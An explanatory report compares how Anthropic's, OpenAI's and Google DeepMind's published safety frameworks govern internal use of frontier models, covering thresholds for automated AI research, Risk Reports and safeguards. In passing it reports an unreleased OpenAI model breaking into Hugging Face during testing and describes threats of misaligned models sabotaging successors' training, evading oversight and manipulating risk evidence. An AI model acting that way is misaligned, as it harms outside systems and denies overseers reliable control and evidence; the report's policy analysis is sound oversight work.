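# How AI Developers' Published Safety Frameworks Treat Internal Deployment

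## What safety frameworks are and what counts as internal use

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the precautions it plans to take if it finds them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies first wrote them voluntarily, but California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

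Much of the thinking behind these documents concerns outsiders, such as a customer who wants help with a pathogen. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three companies belong to, frameworks focus on misuse more than other industries' safety rules do. But a developer's own staff and automated systems work with a model before any customer does, and some models never reach customers. Whether a framework's rules apply to a model used internally depends on the wording of particular clauses, and very often on what the company means by "deployment".

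### How a framework works

The Frontier Model Forum calls the basic form of these frameworks "if-then". If a model has a certain ability, the developer must take certain steps before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) describes this process in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

Before a deployment, OpenAI's staff first run automated evaluations on the model that approximate the ability they worry about, such as breaking into computer systems. They test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best software available, since a determined attacker would do the same. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

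Developers compare a model's test results with a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for more safeguards. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask human experts to investigate further. The committee bases its formal finding, called a capability determination, on all the evidence, including the scores and how far it trusts the tests.

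The safeguards a developer applies depend on the determination. Safeguards are any measures that lower risk, including access limits, monitoring, security and alignment training. A single threshold can require different safeguards at different stages of a model's development and use. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls during development and protection against misuse for external deployment. For "large-scale internal deployment" it also requires protection against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or taking actions its developer did not intend.

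Staff then write a second report on the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend going ahead, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's assessment of a model called Astra is an example of a determination. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

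In most cases, a developer can continue with a model that crosses a threshold if safeguards bring the risk low enough. The frameworks differ considerably in who decides this and when. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, now decide on the basis of a Risk Report. This report, due every three to six months, assesses Anthropic's released models and some internal ones.

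### The versions and their dates

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more have joined since.

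METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework as of December 2025. Besides the three already named, they were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR found deployment measures in all twelve frameworks, but only nine had capability thresholds, the conditions on which the other commitments depend.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog going back to the first version, and Google DeepMind lists its versions online. Together with the dates on OpenAI's two documents, they give this sequence:

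| Date | Developer | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
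| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

Anthropic's version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and four revisions followed within five months, so a statement about "Anthropic's policy" means little without a version number. OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework far less often. In August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. In November it was still classifying its new GPT-6.2 models as High or Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements.

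### One model from training to release

A developer trains a hypothetical model called Heron in January. Late in training, Heron attempts tasks, often by writing code and using software tools, and the training process rewards success. Nobody relies on Heron for work yet, but it is already acting on computers, and that can go wrong. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

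In February, safety staff test a saved copy of Heron and a few researchers try it. In March, the company opens it to all employees. Heron writes production code, reads internal documents and runs experiments overnight, and some of its code is used in training its successor. Customers get access in June.

| Heron's calendar | "Development" | "Internal deployment" | "Deployment", if it means release |
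|---|---|---|---|
| January: training | Yes | No | No |
| February: first tests by staff | Yes | No | No |
| March to May: company-wide use | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| June onwards: release | No | Yes, staff go on using it | Yes |

Internal deployment, or internal use, means that the developer's own staff or automated systems use a model for real work, whether or not the company ever releases it. "Development" is a looser term. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This requirement appears under a heading that mentions internal use, so "development" there seems to include Heron's internal use in the spring as well.

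"Deployment" is the most troublesome term when used on its own. OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes frontier models that it plans to release, and also agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. But in a summary sentence in the same document, OpenAI commits not to deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, without specifying whether this includes internal deployment. If "deploy" means release, the commitment doesn't apply until June. By then Heron has had access to the company's code for three months and could already have done damage there. If the company holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, a rule about release may never apply.

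Anthropic reduces the ambiguity in its current policy by writing "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed". It is still unclear where testing ends and internal use begins between February and March, when a researcher who tries Heron on a real bug is arguably doing both. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, would count every use beyond safety testing as internal deployment, except continued training of the model itself. Others draw the line by scale. For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", so the question doesn't cover narrow use.

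OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a more recent post from November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment by where a model is used, with a separate heading for each. According to EconoTimes, a model must pass a safety review before each move between these stages, and OpenAI tests its behaviour before employees use it outside the research environment. These categories are clearer than the single term "deployment", but it is less clear where a model belongs if it does real research work without ever leaving the research environment.

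### The risks of internal use

The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that outside evaluators have usually examined models through external interfaces shortly before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern models inside the company. The developers' frameworks name four dangers that can arise even if a model has no outside customers.

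A misaligned model could sabotage the company's work. Anthropic considers this risk most relevant, in the near term, to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because a misaligned model there could tamper with its successors' training and with the evidence about their safety.

A model that automates AI research could also produce new abilities and new risks faster than the people in charge of the research can assess them. OpenAI warns that its current oversight might then fail to catch those risks, including risks to human control of the system.

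An employee could misuse a model, because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic wants controls that would work even against a company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive.

Finally, someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief needs only the weights to run a copy. Anthropic lists theft and unauthorised modification of weights among the routes to catastrophic harm, and both can happen before a model is released.

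### Commitments, plans and recommendations

Two frameworks can mention the same danger but bind developers very differently. A commitment is a developer's promise to do or not do something, worded so that others can later check whether the developer kept it. A stated plan is what the developer expects to do, but it remains free to change course. A recommendation describes what developers in general ought to do, and the company that writes it might not follow it.

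Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

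The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to matters a great deal for internal use. On sabotage, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry it out, probably with the help of internal monitoring, restrictions and code review. Anthropic itself commits only to describing its systems, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard too, but does not guarantee it.

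Labels do not always show how firm a commitment is. Anthropic heads one column of its table "our plan as a company", then explains in a footnote that the column summarises "commitments" from elsewhere. Some of those come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", so readers have to trace each item back to its source. They also have to check the status of older material, because the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online still includes detailed safeguard plans from October 2024, described as "non-binding".

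Some commitments are also conditional. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would resume once it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer.

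An unconditional promise can still commit a developer to little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment in OpenAI's second version. But he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The text largely supports his complaint. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, lets the Safety Advisory Group judge what is sufficient, and says its examples are not a definitive checklist.

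Companies also publish aspirations before they turn them into rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described above. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is acceptably safe. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

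## Research-automation thresholds and why internal duties hang on them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all watch for models that can automate AI research. A research-automation threshold is a capability threshold based on how much of this research a model can do itself or how much it can speed the research up. Many of the rules for internal deployment apply only once a model reaches such a threshold, or a related one for misalignment, so a threshold's exact wording affects how a company must treat a model it never releases.

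### The current definitions

A company can define this threshold by how many of its researchers a model could replace, or by how much the model speeds up AI progress. Anthropic uses both tests in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, and OpenAI uses both for its Critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a separate level for each test.

| Level | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
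|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | As much impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No test |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
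| Google, acceleration level 1 | No test | Use of the model has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at about the same cost | No test |

Anthropic's threshold formally covers every field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. The speed test also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and to think that the trend is likely to lead to greater acceleration.

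OpenAI's High level is much lower than the others. It concerns the model's overall effect on the company's researchers, so agents that still need a lot of supervision could reach it if they help enough. At Critical, OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, meaning it might appear before progress speeds up, and the faster model generation a lagging indicator. The faster pace has to last for several months, so OpenAI could only confirm it well after the acceleration had begun.

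Google puts no number on "substantially", so its staff have to decide what counts. "Any team" is also ambiguous. If it means every team, the required level of automation is close to Anthropic's, but if one fully automated team is enough, it is far lower. Cost could also matter, because if AI researchers cost three times as much as human ones, Anthropic would still count them as replacements and Google probably wouldn't.

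### From self-replication to research

Developers at first worried more about a model that could escape and survive on its own. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically. According to the changelog, Anthropic had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that abilities at that level required the stricter standard. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic was concerned that such models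 could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them, and thought they might also give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

Five months later, Anthropic divided this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could make AI systems scale up dramatically faster.

By April 2026, after the rewrite that February, the policy again had a single threshold, which a model would cross only if it could replace the entire research staff or dramatically speed up progress. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work would have crossed a threshold in 2025, but that ability alone is no longer enough. Anthropic partly acknowledges the gap, writing that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding consequences.

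OpenAI made a similar change six months after Anthropic first did. In version 2 of its framework, it split up the Model Autonomy category from the 2023 version. Self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", the abilities that OpenAI measures for every covered deployment. OpenAI gave it this status because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. It moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research because it considered its account of those threats too immature.

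These definitions still use the wording of April 2025, despite several later announcements about the framework. OpenAI wrote them before its agents did much research. When it published a separate document for legal compliance in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In late September, it was still working on rules for training runs.

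Version 3.1 of Google's framework recently added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for risks that Google considers significant but less than severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". A model could have these abilities without being very good at AI research.

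### How much acceleration counts

In a footnote to its speed test, Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If, in a normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, its "effective scaleup" is 9-fold. This growth compounds, so a developer moving at double the rate would achieve 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

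OpenAI's Critical level needs a much larger speed-up. If a model generation takes a fifth of the usual time, five years of progress fit into one. From Anthropic's baseline, that would be 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049-fold growth. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 "sped up to just 4 weeks", which implies that the step would have taken about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

| Pace | Time for a 20-week step | Growth in a year |
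|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 weeks | 9-fold |
| Double (Anthropic) | 10 weeks | 81-fold |
| Five times (OpenAI, Critical) | 4 weeks | 59,049-fold |

OpenAI always compares with the 2024 pace of progress, while Anthropic compares with ordinary progress, meaning progress that happens without significant help from AI. If both used the same baseline, Anthropic would reach its threshold well before OpenAI. But if ordinary progress rose above two and a half times its 2024 pace, for instance because of much larger computing budgets, Anthropic's threshold of double the ordinary rate would be more than five times the 2024 rate, and OpenAI's speed test could be met first.

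The baseline matters because AI progress has already sped up once for a different reason. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the acceleration in several measures seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

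The pace has already more than doubled from a baseline of 6 points a year. If Anthropic treats 14 points as the normal rate, the pace would have to reach 28 points a year to double. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 are about 4.4 points apart, so a gain of that size every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, would add up to roughly 57 points a year. The index doesn't measure exactly what either company means by progress, but on this measure OpenAI's Critical speed test appears about twice as demanding as Anthropic's, even when Anthropic's uses the faster baseline.

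Anthropic has changed its baseline to deal with a related problem. In April 2026, it compared the actual rate of progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI systems doing research kept it at 9-fold. This would have counted as a doubling, because two years of 3-fold progress equal one year of 9-fold progress, even though nobody outside would have noticed a change in pace.

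Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period that Anthropic has observed without much AI help, measured over at least three model generations. In the same example, progress would now have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic previously required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, but now requires that this "seems likely". It explained that the threshold is meant for the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, there might be good reason to expect progress to continue at the same speed.

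This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less useful as a guide to internal risk. In the example, AI contributes half of all progress and may well write most of the code and run most of the experiments. A misaligned model in that position could do just as much damage to its successors whether or not the company's overall progress was speeding up.

Google's acceleration level could come earlier or later than both, since it has no numerical threshold. OpenAI's High level is the most likely to come first, because useful assistants can spread through a company before the overall pace of research changes much.

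### Why internal rules depend on this ability

A model that knows how to make a pathogen leads to harm only if someone who wants to make one gets access to it. Most people who might try are outside the company, so release safeguards and security against theft address much of the danger. A model that does AI research, however, is most useful to the company that built it. Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, works for its developer for three months before release. If during that time it produces a dangerous successor or sabotages the successor's training, a rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent this.

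Anthropic argues that AI research alone could accelerate progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly. It described a more specific threat in May 2025, when it explained why its security standard for models that can automate entry-level research need not cover sophisticated insiders. It wrote that the threats it had in mind at that level generally involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than stolen weights.

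Google's rules for accepting risk distinguish between misuse thresholds and machine-learning research thresholds. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, such as the one for cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards to bring the risk to an acceptable level "only for external deployment". For machine-learning research thresholds, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment". Google says it treats the two differently because the kinds of deployment that could lead to severe harm are different for each.

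A further, practical reason is that Google can use its own experience of speeding up research as evidence, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. By contrast, it tests for misuse conservatively because outsiders may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. The drawback of relying on Google's own experience is that staff have to use a model for real work first, and the acceleration level by definition applies only to a model that "has been used" to speed up development.

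At Anthropic, reaching the threshold can trigger external review of a Risk Report, and the risks of automated research help determine which internal models the reports cover. OpenAI ties fewer duties to research automation. For High self-improvement, its table of thresholds specifically requires only security controls. It requires protection against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment at High cybersecurity instead, reasoning that a model good at hacking could get past the systems meant to contain it. Self-improvement brings stricter duties during development only at the Critical level, as is true of every other category OpenAI tracks.

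### What the thresholds leave out

Suppose that Heron is very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at AI research, and that its developer doesn't release it but lets employees use it. Under Google's rules, the company would have to protect the weights, but it wouldn't need additional misuse safeguards for its own staff, because Google considers existing controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for the insider risks at its current misuse thresholds. Under Anthropic's policy, the model wouldn't have to appear in a Risk Report for its biological abilities alone, because internal models come into scope through risks from misalignment or automated research.

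Google's argument has some merit because a few thousand vetted employees are a much smaller group than the public. It is weaker for a model that would let one employee do what once took a team of specialists. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders who have the highest level of access, but only for models at or above the automated-research threshold.

A model may also be too weak to reach a research-automation threshold and still do most of a laboratory's work. Agents that can handle everything except choosing which experiments to run, for example, cannot replace Anthropic's "entire set" of researchers. The companies have partly covered this case with thresholds based on misalignment. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings applies to AI that a company relies on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate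 capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Google's stealth level leads to periodic assessments that include high-risk internal uses. Both can apply long before full automation, though staff at each company have to judge whether a model is good enough at deceiving them to meet the threshold.

OpenAI restricted internal work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, so a threshold for self-improvement alone would not have triggered the restrictions. OpenAI required the strictest security for work involving Astra, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

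The restrictions also had a limited effect on the total amount of research. OpenAI's 6 September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's teams used their chips for reinforcement learning. In the week after the new rules, the share going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. OpenAI considered this consistent with researchers moving some work to less restricted models. Automated research can come from many models working together, so limits on one model may do little to slow it.

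### What developers have found about their own models

In April 2025, OpenAI stated that it had no model with Critical capabilities in any category. In September 2026, it described Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, as the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI had therefore not placed any earlier model at Critical for self-improvement.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is a company target and doesn't correspond to a level in the Preparedness Framework. An intern that needs direction is plainly short of a superhuman research scientist, but it might have as much impact as the engineering assistant that defines High. OpenAI did not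 say in the post whether it had reached High. It said that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

More detailed figures came on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post with the same main title and the subtitle "The jagged frontier". OpenAI estimated how often agents completed the research tasks given to them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by how long a task would take a person:

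| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Agents with this record could not take over all of OpenAI's research, because they fail more than half of the tasks that a person could finish in a morning.

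The case for High is stronger, because that level depends on how much agents help. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and running time is a weak measure of quality. In interviews, researchers still complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

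Anthropic's figures support different conclusions about the two halves of its threshold. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic is therefore a long way from replacing its entire research staff, but the share of work led by Claude rose very steeply in six months.

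Anthropic may be much closer to its threshold on speed. In an outside assessment published in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold, double the historical rate, is well inside that interval. With a baseline of 9-fold growth a year, 1.9 times the rate would mean about 65-fold growth a year, and the interval would run from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

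METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The estimate covers clearly defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. It also uses a historical rate, which may be lower than the fastest extended rate that Anthropic added to its test in July. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Anthropic promised to act if it should "observe or expect" a doubling, and an estimate of 1.9 makes it reasonable to consider whether to expect one. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold.

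Google can use the same kind of evidence about itself, but its framework contains no figure that outsiders could compare that evidence with.

### The difficulty of measuring it

After the July revision, Anthropic admitted that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The main difficulty is that measuring how much AI has sped up research requires knowing how quickly the same staff, with the same chips, would have progressed without it. Nobody can observe that rate, and no frontier developer is going to run half of its research without AI for a year to estimate it.

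Companies measure activity instead. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. It considers the amount of code written easy to count but hard to interpret. Success on real tasks may be more informative, but the mix of tasks changes as researchers learn what to delegate, which may explain part of the rise from 23 to 46 percent.

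Tasks counted as successful may also have involved human help. In OpenAI's September analysis, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Even a good measure of researchers' productivity would not be enough to tell whether a threshold had been crossed, because the tasks agents do worst limit the pace of research. Suppose half of a project's time goes on something agents cannot speed up, such as waiting for a training run. If they did everything else instantly, the project would take half as long, which is just enough for Anthropic's doubling. To reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, they would have to cut the original time by 80 percent. For this reason, Anthropic warns in its footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

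Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by measuring the finished models. They tend to test subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

AI systems also do some of the measuring. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic's 26 percent relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This is probably the only practical way to grade so much work. But Anthropic also warns, in the policy that defines its threshold, that by the time a model reaches that threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

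## Anthropic: from safeguards on internal users to reports on internal models

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required safeguards against misuse by its own staff, and a written case about misalignment once a model could do a junior researcher's job. Since then, Anthropic has mostly promised to publish what it knows about the risks of its internal models, which it can do after staff have started using the models.

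### Employees as users

Anthropic later said that the first version of its safety framework, from September 2023, covered training as well as deployment, so it applied long before any customer had access. How it treated employees who used a model is less clear. When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it listed new rules for internal use as a clarification, which suggests that the first version had not clearly distinguished staff from the public.

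Under version 2.0, a model at the stricter safeguard level, ASL-3, still had to pass intensive red-teaming before general access, with testers attacking its safeguards as a malicious user would. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders, Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. This makes sense for staff, who may need a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. There is little point in testing whether employees can get around refusals the company has switched off, so safety depends on who has access and whether anyone checks what they do with it.

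Version 2.2, from May 2025, explicitly applied Anthropic's rules for safe use to "internal users (i.e., our employees)" as well as customers. At ASL-3, Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards only if it set criteria for this and showed that other controls provided equivalent assurance. Those controls could include vetting users, securing access, monitoring, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

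These rules covered people misusing a model. They applied, for example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, but skill at AI research did not trigger them. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher instead required tighter weight security and an "affirmative case" about misalignment. In the affirmative case, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

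Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, but it did not promise to publish the affirmative case. According to a footnote, if it didn't deploy a model publicly, it would probably share evaluation details with a US government body instead, so the public might never have heard of a model that stayed inside the company.

The affirmative case never became mandatory. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot version at Anthropic that October as practice, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models deployed that summer would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than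 it would like. It still published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

### How a Risk Report works

In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped listing specific safeguards for future models, an approach it had found "overly rigid", and dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case. It introduced Risk Reports and a new threshold for AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them. Anthropic later described this threshold as similar in spirit to the entry-level research threshold, but thought several past models would meet the new one. The new policy therefore covered misalignment in models that had never triggered the old requirement.

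A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under version 3.4, an internal model is in scope if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Models that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" are always in scope, but the policy defines none of these terms. Research in which an agent runs experiments all night and a researcher checks the results each morning may or may not count as fully autonomous.

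In February, the test in version 3.0 compared an internal model with Anthropic's public models and counted all four dangers in the policy's table, including both kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. By July, Anthropic had dropped the weapons risks from this test, leaving only misalignment and automated research, but no changelog entry mentions the removal.

The change of comparison could matter just as much. Suppose Anthropic reports on an internal model that is much riskier than anything it has released, then starts using a second internal model with the same level of risk. The second model would be in scope under the February wording, but might not be under the July wording because its risks don't exceed those in the earlier report. This saves Anthropic from repeating an analysis, but readers might never learn that the second model exists.

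Reports are due every three to six months. Since July, each has had a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee complete information about later events. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, follows these rules. It opens Heron to all staff on 1 March and publishes a Risk Report on 15 March that covers events up to 15 February. That report doesn't cover Heron, and the next one may not appear until 15 September, three months after customers get access.

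Anthropic has a separate rule for such gaps. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If Heron's developer makes it on 1 March, the analysis is due by 31 March, but if the developer waits until 1 May, it can publish on 31 May, the day before release.

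For each model in scope, a Risk Report must include test results, the safeguards in place on the coverage date, and a discussion of how well those safeguards work. Anthropic must also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. This is probably the closest the current policy comes to a binding rule on internal monitoring, because Anthropic can choose how much monitoring to do but must disclose any noteworthy cut.

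Each report must also review decisions Anthropic made between reports to use in-scope models internally. Anthropic must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. Staff may have used a model for months by then, so the review mainly helps with future decisions. Read strictly, the requirement could also miss a model that Anthropic adopted and retired between two coverage dates, because only models in use on a coverage date are in scope.

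Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues for criticism. Version 3.0 required feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but the current text calls only for comprehensive internal feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's development and deployment plans. Afterwards they must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Under version 2.2, they had to inform both before going ahead with a deployment.

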